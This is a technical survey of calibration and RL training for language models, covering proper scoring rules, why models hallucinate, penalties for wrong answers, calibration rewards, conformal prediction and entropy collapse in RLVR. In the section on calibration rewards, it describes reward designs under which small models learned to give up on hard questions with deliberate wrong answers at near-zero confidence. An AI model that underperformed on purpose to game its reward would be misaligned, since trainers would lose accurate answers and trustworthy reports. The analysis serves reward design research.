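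The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. It is proper because stating q when the true probability is p raises the expected penalty by the KL divergence between the two, which is never negative. It differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes. A wrong answer at 99.9% confidence gets a penalty of just under 1 under the Brier score and 6.9 under the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit.

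Estimates also get better proper scores when they separate more reliable answers from less reliable ones. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 50% chance. Stating 0.7 every time is perfectly calibrated and gives an average squared error of 0.21. Stating 0.9 for the first half and 0.5 for the second reduces the error to 0.17.

### Why a calibrated model still invents facts

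In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The training loss is the logarithmic score, so pretraining pushes the model towards calibration. If the model gave too much total probability to the texts it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down slightly would lower the loss. A model flexible enough to make such adjustments therefore can't have this fault at a minimum of the loss.

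*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model with this kind of calibration must produce some falsehoods, even if its training text contains none. The proof uses the model's own probabilities to sort texts into valid and invalid ones. The model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice the error rate of this sorting. The sorting is easy for grammar, which follows patterns, but hard for facts such as a stranger's birthday, which the model can't infer from anything else it has read.

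For facts without a pattern, they derive a lower bound that holds with 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. The share s matters because the number of facts that appear only once indicates how many are missing from the data. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates per birthday, s at 20% and perfect calibration, the model's error rate is at least 18%. With one million examples and the other values unchanged, that minimum falls to 8%. Capital cities appear many times in the data, so s is near zero for them and the formula gives no useful minimum.

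Calibration in this theorem concerns the probabilities of whole texts, while a user wants to know how far to trust one answer. These can conflict, because a model that outputs "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in its training text is less calibrated as a predictor of text but more useful as a source. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a well-behaved model should be poorly calibrated as a predictor of text, which means that later training has to teach it to abstain.

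### Why accuracy grading rewards guessing

Most tests favor guessing over admitting uncertainty. Under accuracy grading, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never optimal under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

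They give an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstains more and makes far fewer errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

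In RLVR, the training reward is the same kind of score. If one sampled response is a correct guess and another is "I don't know", GRPO reinforces the guess and discourages "I don't know" as much as it discourages a wrong guess.

A test can remove the incentive by deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that the tester wants a model to have before it answers. The expected score of answering is then

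p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is above t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The preprint gives it as 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it pays to answer. At 60% the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and abstaining, worth 0, is better. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.9. Paying 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentives.

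Examiners have long deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose that the main benchmarks do the same and state the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric. They recommend this instead of building more tests for hallucination. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers readily scores better when the confidence threshold t is low, and one that often abstains scores better when t is high. Stating the penalty lets a single model adapt and do well at every t. Testers can check whether a model adapts by comparing its accuracy and error rate at different thresholds, without asking it to state its confidence as a number.

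The idea was tested on four models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 4,326 SimpleQA questions. To reduce hallucination, each model wrote two answers to a question and abstained if it judged them inconsistent. This lowered all four models' scores on ordinary accuracy, with GPT-5's falling from 0.49 to 0.42. When the scoring included a stated penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the same method raised all four scores, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30.

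The remedy also did better in every case with a hidden penalty of 1 (GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.28), so the penalty alone was enough to reverse the result. Stating the penalty had a separate benefit because it led the models to abstain more at higher thresholds, even without the remedy.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that accuracy will never reach 100%, even with better models and web search, because some real questions have no available answer. When a search finds nothing, a model graded on accuracy still does better to guess than to abstain. The summary also says that hallucinations are avoidable, because a model can abstain. This is consistent with the lower bound, which applies to a calibrated model straight out of pretraining.

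Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely attach a threshold to a question, so an open rubric tests something slightly artificial. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does, but that harm varies with the user and the task, so they settle for a somewhat arbitrary penalty that everyone can see. They also acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, since they leave out hedged answers such as "sometime in autumn", and a biography with one false date counts the same as one with twenty.

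A model can use the rule to decide when to answer if its estimate of p is accurate. A model that overestimates p will still answer too often, despite the incentive. If it treats answers with a 60% chance of being correct as if they had a 90% chance, it loses an average of 0.6 points on each one at t = 0.75.

### Paying for right answers and honest confidence

Training can reward the confidence estimate directly. If the Brier score is the only reward, however, a model can get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of zero. With an honest estimate, the expected penalty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is right. This penalty is zero both when the answer is certain to be right and when it is certain to be wrong.

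Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the usual point for a right answer and subtract the squared error of the confidence. A right answer at confidence q earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals p, the probability that the answer is right. That reward is p², which rises with p, so the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right. Suppose a model is choosing between an answer with a 60% chance of being right and one with a 30% chance. Stating the true probability gives an expected reward of 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second, while stating 90% for the first gives 0.27. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward is highest when the model gives the most likely answer and states its true probability, so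 in principle the calibration term does not reduce accuracy.

This reward encourages the model to be honest about its confidence in a guess, but it encourages guessing even more plainly. An answer with a 5% chance of being correct still earns slightly more on average than giving no answer, provided the model labels it as 5%. The surrounding system can then withhold the answer.

Damani and colleagues also work out which other proper scores could replace the Brier term. Let λ be the points for a right answer, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the penalties for stating p when the answer is right and when it is wrong. As p rises, the best expected reward changes at the rate

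λ − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0)

This rate must never be negative if more accurate answers are always to earn at least as much reward. With the Brier score, S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is enough. With the logarithmic score, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite λ is enough.

At λ = 1, an honest attempt at a question with p = 0.3 has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, while a wrong answer with confidence near zero gets almost 0. The honest attempt has the higher expected reward only when p is above about 0.65. A larger λ lowers this threshold but can't bring it to zero.

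### When a wrong answer pays better

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, give a general test for this problem. Their rewards can be any pair of smooth functions, f(c) for a right answer at confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one. A reward never makes it profitable to answer wrongly on purpose, and never makes dishonest confidence better than honest confidence, if and only if it meets three conditions:

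1. At every c, c · f′(c) + (1 − c) · g′(c) = 0, where f′ and g′ are the slopes. If the true chance is c, a small change in the stated confidence then gains as much in one outcome as it loses in the other.
2. As c rises, f never falls and g never rises.
3. As c approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

Comparing the rewards for right and wrong answers near zero confidence is enough, because the best expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). By the second condition, this difference never decreases as p rises, so it is never negative if it starts at zero or above.

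Doubling the Brier penalty breaks the third condition. A right answer then earns 1 − 2(1 − c)², which is −1 at zero confidence, while a wrong answer earns −2c², which is 0. The best expected reward for a real attempt is

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

At p = 0.3, the expected reward of an honest attempt is 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.12, which is lower than the reward of 0 for a deliberate error at zero confidence. With the single penalty, the honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.3² = 0.09, so it is better than the deliberate error. The table gives the expected reward of an honest attempt under several rules. In every row, a deliberate error with confidence at or near zero has a reward of 0.

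| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | p = 10% | p = 30% | p = 60% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty alone | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Correctness minus doubled Brier | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Correctness minus log score | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 |
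| Brier-log hybrid | c | c + ln(1 − c) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

A model can learn to give up without intending to, because training raises the probability of whatever earns more reward. This can be hard to notice. The doubled penalty still rewards a real attempt on questions with p above one half, so the model may give up only on hard questions while its overall accuracy improves. Tan and colleagues saw small models give up in this way when trained on rewards that fail the test.

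Tan and colleagues' hybrid, in the last row, passes even though its penalty for confident errors is unlimited. The logarithmic score fails because it also has an unlimited penalty for right answers at low confidence. A trainer can make it pass by scaling down the penalty and restricting the confidence the model may state. Multiplying the penalty by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, makes the reward pass for confidences above 1/203.

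The ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one also passes, but only in a weak sense. It never rewards a deliberate error, but it doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so a model can claim 100% every time without losing reward. If f strictly rises and g strictly falls, a model maximizes its expected reward only by stating the true probability.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards with the t/(1 − t) penalty. Suppose the examiner draws the threshold t at random and keeps it secret. The model states a confidence c, and its answer counts only if t is below c. Otherwise the examiner treats it as an abstention. The model's best policy is to state its true chance of being right, because it then answers exactly when answering has a positive expected score. If t has density 2(1 − t), which makes thresholds near zero the most common, the average score is 1 − (1 − c)²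 for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. This is the reward of Damani and colleagues. Every reward that passes the test is a weighted sum of scores from such quizzes, plus a fixed amount for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong answers.

The choice among passing rewards matters when training doesn't reach the optimum. At p = 0.7, the single Brier reward loses 0.04 whether the model states 0.5 or 0.9. The hybrid loses 0.05 at 0.5 and 0.13 at 0.9, so it penalizes overconfidence more heavily.

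All these results count an answer as right if the checker accepts it. If the checker wrongly accepts some answers, the best confidence to state is the chance of acceptance, which is higher than the chance of being right. The theorems describe the best possible policy but don't show that a training run will find it.

### Temperature scaling and conformal prediction

Developers can also correct confidence after training, without changing the model. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced, divides all scores by a single number T. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest average logarithmic score on a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases that the model didn't train on.

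The average logarithmic score on the calibration set can't get worse, because the search includes T = 1, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Because only one number is fitted, the result is also likely to hold on new cases of the same kind.

Fitting a single temperature doesn't guarantee calibration. Suppose that, in a problem with two labels, a model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 90%, and 70% of the time when its confidence is 60%. Correcting the first error requires a temperature of about 1.6, and correcting the second requires about 0.5. The fitted temperature is a compromise that can't correct both.

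Conformal prediction does give a guarantee, but for a set of answers instead of a probability. The procedure for a classifier is short:

1. For each of n calibration cases, compute how badly the model did, for example 1 minus the probability it gave the true label.
2. Sort these n numbers from smallest to largest. For a target error rate α, take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff.
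3. For a new case, output every label whose number is at or below the cutoff.

The prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α if the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases. Each calibration case's score is one minus the probability the model gave its true label. With 99 calibration cases and an error rate α of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th lowest score. The new case's score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible ranks, so it falls among the lowest 90 with probability 90%. If the cutoff is 0.85, the set includes every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

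The guarantee holds however good or bad the model is, but a poor model needs larger prediction sets to meet it, and a set containing half the labels is of little use. The 90% is an average over calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, the true rate for any particular calibration set typically varies by about 3 percentage points around 90%, and with 1,000 cases by about 1 point.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over inputs. A method could cover 95% of cases in a common group and 45% in a rare group that makes up a tenth of all cases, and still reach 90% overall. People in the rare group would get much less protection than the overall 90%.

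The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this assumption. It may fail if a hospital calibrates a classifier on images from one scanner and then uses it on images from another. Temperature scaling relies on a similar resemblance between the calibration cases and new ones. Neither method detects by itself when new cases no longer resemble the old ones.

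### Confidence far from the training data

For ReLU networks, a common type, the problem with unfamiliar inputs follows from the architecture. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function within each. If an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, it eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, each label's score changes linearly with the input's distance from the origin.

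Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data and How to Mitigate the Problem* (2019) that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as the input moves away along almost any direction, unless two labels' scores have exactly the same slopes within a region. If the gap between two labels' scores grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, then at a distance of 4 the gap is 2 and the confidence is 88%. At a distance of 20 the gap is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%, although the network may never have seen anything remotely similar. A temperature of 2 only doubles the distance at which the confidence reaches a given level.

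The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. It doesn't apply directly to images, because pixels have a maximum value, or to most language models, because they rescale their activations between layers. It does show that a plain ReLU classifier can't be relied on to become less confident on inputs far from its training data.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig analysed a remedy for classifiers with two labels in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020). The last layer of a classifier multiplies the network's final activations by learned weights to produce the score gap. Their method replaces the single set of weights with a Gaussian distribution over weights that fit the training data about equally well, and averages the resulting probabilities. If the gap has mean m and variance v under this distribution, the averaged confidence is approximately

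σ( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

where σ is the logistic function. Far from the data, the mean and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio settles to a constant and the confidence stops rising.

If the standard deviation in the example also grows by 0.5 per unit, the confidence is 78% at a distance of 4 and 83% at a distance of 20, and it never exceeds about 83.1%. Developers can fit the distribution after ordinary training, without retraining the rest of the network.

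The theorem limits confidence to below 100%, but doesn't bring it down to the 50% that a classifier with no relevant knowledge should have. The limit is lower when the plausible weights differ more. If the standard deviation grew by only 0.05 per unit, the limit would be above 99.9999%, which is hardly better than no limit.

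## Training experiments on entropy

The proofs about entropy explain why reward training narrows a policy, but not how much harm the narrowing does in practice or whether preventing it helps. Researchers have studied both questions mainly on mathematics problems, with open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Most of the methods they tried preserve entropy. The benefit to accuracy is less certain, because the results conflict and some test sets contain only 30 problems.

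### A fitted law and its ceiling

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models from four families on mathematics and programming problems. They used four algorithms, including GRPO, with no entropy bonus and no KL penalty. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy on held-out problems rose quickly and then levelled off. The first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy, and the first 800 accounted for 94% and 93%.

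Accuracy R and entropy H closely followed the curve

R = −a · exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants for a given model and training set. Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.7. Accuracy is then 37% at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 48% at 0.1 nats and 50% at zero. The ceiling is b − a, and a policy whose entropy is nearly gone has almost nothing left to gain from further training.

Cui and colleagues fitted the law's constants to the first 36 steps of training, then used them to forecast the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The constants barely changed with the algorithm but varied smoothly with model size, so runs on small models could help to forecast the results of large ones.

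A close fit doesn't show that the loss of entropy causes the plateau. Entropy and accuracy each change smoothly in one direction during a run, and a curve with two adjustable constants can match many such pairs. Nor is the law by itself a reason to preserve entropy, because higher entropy on a fixed curve means lower accuracy. A method that preserves entropy helps only if it moves the model onto a better curve. Cui and colleagues argue that this is possible, since they attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy rather than to reinforcement learning itself. They also concede that the law may not be universal, because other researchers saw different patterns with different models or off-policy training data.

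*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes, however, that other researchers trained models to minimise entropy and saw accuracy improve. It asks whether entropy has any direct causal effect on accuracy. Petrenko and colleagues explain such gains by arguing that if a base policy already favours right answers, sharpening it makes the first attempt more accurate. The sharpened model then solves fewer problems when it gets many attempts.

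### Restraining a few tokens

Entropy falls when a token's advantage and its log-probability are positively correlated. Cui and colleagues tracked the covariance between the two while they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. It stayed positive throughout, was largest when entropy fell fastest and was higher on easy problems than on hard ones. A small share of tokens contributed most of it. Standard entropy bonuses and KL penalties didn't work well in their tests, so they designed two methods that restrain only the tokens that contribute heavily to the covariance.

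Both methods start by scoring each sampled token. The score multiplies how far the token's log-probability is above the batch average by how far its advantage is above average. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the formulas for what follows. Clip-Cov has three further steps:

1. Find the tokens whose score lies in a chosen high range.
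2. Pick a small number of them at random.
3. Set their gradients to zero, so that the update ignores them.

KL-Cov ranks all tokens by score and adds a KL penalty to those at the top. The penalty measures distance from the policy that generated the batch, not from the base policy, so it slows change at those tokens without keeping the model close to its starting point. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) applies it to 0.02% of tokens, with a coefficient of 1. Cui and colleagues collected eight responses to each of 512 problems at a time. If those responses averaged 1,000 tokens, a 0.02% setting would penalize about 800 of four million tokens.

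Many of the highest scores go to unlikely tokens in wrong responses. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.3 and the average advantage is zero. A token with a probability of 99% in a right response with an advantage of 1.7 scores 0.29 × 1.7, or about 0.5. A token with a probability of 1% in a wrong response with an advantage of −0.6 scores −4.3 × −0.6, or about 2.6. Training makes the unlikely token even rarer, which also narrows the distribution. Consistent with this, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) found in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* that in models trained with GRPO, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 83% to 92% of the positive covariance in wrong responses, but only about 10% in right ones.

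Cui's team published benchmark results in *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for verl, the open-source training software they used. The averages cover seven mathematics benchmarks. AIME and AMC are school competitions, and "clip-higher" means GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit.

| Method | 7B, average | 32B, average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, AIME 2025 | 32B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 16.2 | 69.7 |
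| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 22.3 | 69.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 22.7 | 67.2 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 30.8 | 74.5 |

KL-Cov scored higher than GRPO on all seven benchmarks at both model sizes, and Clip-Cov did so on all except AMC. Once GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times higher. So KL-Cov departed from the curve on which higher entropy means lower accuracy.

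The size of the gain is harder to judge. About two-thirds of KL-Cov's improvement at 32B comes from the two AIME sets, which have 30 problems each. A gain of 15 percentage points on one of them amounts to four or five problems. The table gives a single score for each method, with no range over repeated training runs. (The listed averages also differ by about half a point from plain means of the seven scores, though the gains come out the same.)

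### Moving the clipping limits

A trainer can also preserve entropy by changing which updates the algorithm discards. DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which mainly affects unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 90% can't grow by even 20%, because that would take it above 100%. A token that starts at 1% and reaches the limit in every round would be at 6.2% after ten rounds under the usual limit and at 11.8% under DAPO's.

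*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) used random rewards to separate the effect of clipping from the effect of learning. With random rewards, no response is better than any other on average, so a consistent change in entropy must come from the training procedure. The upper clipping limit, which restricts increases in a token's probability, lowered entropy, while the lower limit, which restricts decreases, raised it.

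With real rewards on mathematics problems, entropy again rose when the researchers removed the upper limit and fell when they removed the lower one. Real rewards also lowered entropy themselves, which the researchers attribute to the model learning to avoid wrong reasoning. Some of the collapse in ordinary GRPO is therefore a side effect of the limits, which trainers can change. The researchers conclude that well-chosen limits can prevent collapse without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty.

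Using the same pair of limits for every token is still crude. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) sorts updates by whether the token is likely (above 70%) or unlikely (at most 30%) and whether its probability is rising or falling. Entropy falls when likely tokens gain probability or unlikely ones lose it, and rises in the opposite cases. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint* (2025) instead limits how much entropy may rise or fall from one policy to the next, so the limit covers the whole distribution and not only the sampled tokens.

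### Controllers that follow the entropy

A fixed setting can be too weak early in training and too strong later. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tests an entropy bonus whose coefficient changes during training to keep entropy above a threshold. One version sets the threshold at 0.3657, the entropy of the model's responses to 1,000 training problems before training started.

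The experiment compares this adaptive bonus with Clip-Cov, KL-Cov and a control called Rand-Pos-Clip. Clip-Cov might slow a collapse merely by discarding updates, whether or not covariance is a good way to choose them. Rand-Pos-Clip therefore discards the same share of tokens but picks them at random from responses with a positive advantage.

Petrenko and colleagues built two controllers of their own. REPO uses the adjusted advantage from their proof, A − βL, which works like an entropy bonus. An unlikely token in a right response gets extra credit, and one in a wrong response gets a smaller penalty. A version called REPO-R makes β proportional to the size of the advantage. The controller then adjusts the overall strength after each round:

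1. Record the policy's entropy in the first round as the target.
2. If entropy is below the target, double the strength. If it is above, halve it.
3. If the strength falls below a minimum, reverse its sign, so that the method starts pushing entropy down.

The method needs only the probability of each sampled token, whereas an ordinary entropy bonus needs the probabilities of the entire vocabulary at every position, which takes a lot of memory.

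ADAPO, their other controller, adjusts DAPO's upper clipping limit, which starts at 0.28. The limit rises by 5% whenever entropy is below its initial value, up to a maximum of 0.32, and falls by 5% whenever entropy is above that value, down to a minimum of 0.2.

They tested both on Qwen-3-8B and Qwen-3-32B. The tasks were AppWorld, a benchmark that uses automated tests to check whether a tool-using agent completed its task, and competition mathematics problems, made harder by a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. Models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy during training. REPO-R and ADAPO kept entropy steady and reached higher accuracy than GRPO and DAPO, the methods they modify. The curves average several runs with different random seeds, so the evidence is stronger than a single-run comparison.

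Accuracy correlated more strongly with total entropy over training than with final entropy. Runs that differed in entropy only in the last few steps ended with similar accuracy. The correlation was stronger on AppWorld than on AIME, perhaps because Qwen's developers had already optimised these models heavily for AIME-style problems, leaving little to discover.

The best evidence that entropy collapse does harm comes from training a model on one task and then another. Petrenko and colleagues took the best 8B checkpoints from the mathematics runs and trained them further on AppWorld, and also did the reverse, with three seeds each. Models first trained with GRPO did badly in the second stage. Those first trained with DAPO, and especially REPO, started it with high entropy and kept exploring. The models may differ in other ways too, but the result fits the idea that a collapsed policy has trouble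 learning anything new.

### Rounding errors

Part of the collapse in earlier experiments may come from the number format. Rounding log-probabilities to bfloat16 biases the clipping ratio upwards, but the average bias is tiny, so the proof didn't settle whether it matters. For tokens with a probability near 5%, log-probabilities in this format are 1/64 apart, and the ratio can be wrong by up to about 1.6%. Petrenko and colleagues found that with rounding, more tokens hit the upper clipping limit and fewer hit the lower one. Both changes tend to lower entropy.

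They then computed the ratio at full precision and also trained in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps. DAPO's entropy had collapsed on AppWorld with Qwen-3-8B, but after these changes it rose rapidly. The result shows that implementation details can reverse the direction of the entropy curve, and some reported collapses may have been artefacts of that kind. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rounding the ratio, because both changes were made together and FP16 also reduces the mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them.

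Their highest AppWorld score came from RLOO, without REPO or ADAPO. RLOO is a simple method that subtracts from each response's reward the average reward of the other responses to the same problem. Qwen-3-32B, trained this way in FP16, solved 79% of the 168 normal test tasks and 71% of the 417 harder ones, the best result on the benchmark when they submitted it. RLOO makes only one update per batch, so clipping has no effect. Training is slower, though, because the system can't generate new responses while it trains. REPO and ADAPO are more useful when a trainer wants several updates from each batch.

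### A floor built into the output layer

*Entropy Regularizing Activation* (Kang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) builds a minimum entropy into the model's output layer. The method, ERA, passes the network's outputs through a formula before they become probabilities. For a robot controller that chooses movements from a bell curve, the formula widens the curve enough to meet the minimum. For an image classifier, it adjusts the scores so that the entropy over labels can't fall below the minimum. The training objective needs no entropy term, so the trainer doesn't have to balance entropy against reward.

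In text, a floor at every position would force in stray tokens, so Kang and colleagues let the language model generate text with its ordinary probabilities and change only the update:

1. The model writes its responses, and GRPO computes the advantages as usual.
2. For each response, the trainer averages the entropy of the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, since the others can safely have almost none.
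3. If this average is too low, the trainer multiplies the scores by a constant k above 1 at tokens with a positive advantage. It then computes the update as if the sharper probabilities had produced the text. If the average is too high, it divides the scores by k.
4. The trainer adjusts the advantages by the opposite factor, so that these tokens don't get outsized updates.

Sharpening the probabilities used in the update can raise entropy. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30% and earn the same positive advantage. In an ordinary update, their effects cancel on average, so the probabilities don't change. With k = 2, the update is calculated as if the probabilities were 84% and 16%. The second token still appears in 30% of samples rather than 16%, so the update shifts probability towards it.

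Kang and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, ERA keeps the policy's entropy above a fixed level during training. But nothing enforces this minimum when the trained language model generates text, so ERA can't prevent loops at that stage.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ERA improved on GRPO's score by 9.0% on AIME 2024 and 37.4% on AIME 2025. These gains are relative to GRPO's score, so a large percentage can mean few extra problems solved. A 37.4% improvement on a score of 10%, for example, gives 13.7%, or about one more problem out of 30. In simulated robot control, ERA did more than 30% better on the HumanoidBench tasks than soft actor-critic, a standard method that already uses an entropy bonus. It also improved the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, by 0.69% on ImageNet. ERA added less than 7% to the computation.

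### When entropy doesn't predict accuracy

The broadest side-by-side test gives little support for using entropy as a target. Yu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six methods, using the same 8,000 problems and sampling settings. Two of the methods, EP-GRPO and GTPO, were newer variants of GRPO. EP-GRPO weights advantages according to entropy, and GTPO restrains updates that would increase entropy. The averages below cover five mathematics benchmarks, with the model always choosing its most likely token. Pass@64 is the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers to a problem from MATH500, a set of 500 problems, is right.

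| Method | 3B, average | 3B, pass@64 | 7B, average | 7B, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.1 | 92.8 | 19.5 | 94.8 |
| GRPO | 24.4 | 93.0 | 31.7 | 93.0 |
| DAPO | 24.4 | 91.2 | 33.4 | 92.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 27.8 | 93.2 | 28.6 (before failure) | – |
| KL-Cov | 23.4 | 93.6 | 35.7 | 94.0 |
| EP-GRPO | 22.8 | 93.2 | 31.0 | 94.8 |
| GTPO | 24.0 | 85.6 | 31.4 | 89.6 |

GTPO's entropy was close to zero a quarter of the way through training, but its average score was within half a point of GRPO's at both 3B and 7B. At 3B, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and had the highest average score. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training, but scored below GRPO at 3B and above it at 7B.

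GTPO had by far the lowest pass@64. Models with the same accuracy on one attempt can have very different success rates over many attempts. For example, a model that solves every problem half the time and a model that always solves the same half of the problems both score 50% on one attempt. With 64 attempts, the first solves nearly every problem, while the second still solves only half. A collapsed policy resembles the second model, so its low pass@64 matters most in a system that takes many samples or continues to train.

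*Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026) found a similar split before reinforcement learning. It compared starting models on geometry problems. One had learned from a teacher's feedback on its own responses, and the others had learned by copying worked examples. The model trained with feedback had about five to eight times as much entropy. It did worse with a single attempt but better with four or more. At 16 attempts, it led one of the copying models by 5.2 percentage points and another by 2.0, though the smaller lead could be due to chance.

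Yu and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, found that wrong responses usually have higher entropy than right ones. When they compared responses to the same questions, this held for all 12 combinations of method and size, and the difference was statistically significant in ten. A method that preserves entropy may therefore preserve variety among wrong responses.

They also measured variety among correct solutions by sorting them by strategy and computing an effective number of strategies. This number is e raised to the entropy of the strategy distribution, so two strategies used equally often count as 2. A shift to 70/30 reduces it to 1.84, or 92% of the original. The trained models kept between 84% and almost 100%. Models that kept more tended to have a higher pass@64, and at 7B ranking the models by either measure gave the same order, though there were only five models.

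The covariance account of why entropy changes predicted those changes much better than entropy predicted accuracy. It gave the right direction for 42 of 44 changes between successive checkpoints, with a median error of 12.7% in their size. A trainer can predict and control entropy quite well without knowing whether the model will benefit.

In this comparison, Yu and colleagues ran each method only once, on a single family of models with at most seven billion parameters. They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, so the results may not carry over to training all the weights. One AIME problem moves a five-benchmark average by 0.67 points, and KL-Cov's lead over DAPO at 7B was only 2.3 points. The results are too noisy to show which method is best, but they are evidence against judging a model's quality by its entropy curve.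 They don't contradict the larger gains that Cui's team reported at 32B.

### Runaway text and exploding entropy

One of these runs ended in runaway output. The 7B model trained with Clip-Cov solved 60.8% of the MATH500 problems at step 3,600 but only one problem (0.2%) at step 4,000. (Yu and colleagues also give 72.8% for step 3,600 in their results table, without explaining the difference.) Its responses grew until they filled the length limit. The share of responses with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%, and the model did not recover.

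The training method plausibly explains why the model did not recover. If all eight responses to a problem fail, their advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from them and Clip-Cov has no covariance to act on. During the failure, most updates had no useful difference in reward and no token for Clip-Cov to restrain. Clip-Cov preserves entropy by removing a few updates, and it has no mechanism for restoring a model that has stopped finishing its answers. The initial cause of the failure is unknown.

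Entropy can also grow out of control. Petrenko and colleagues saw this with DAPO on the 32B model, so their controllers can lower entropy as well as raise it. If entropy rises until the responses are incoherent, they all fail and get the same mark, and the model again has nothing to learn from.

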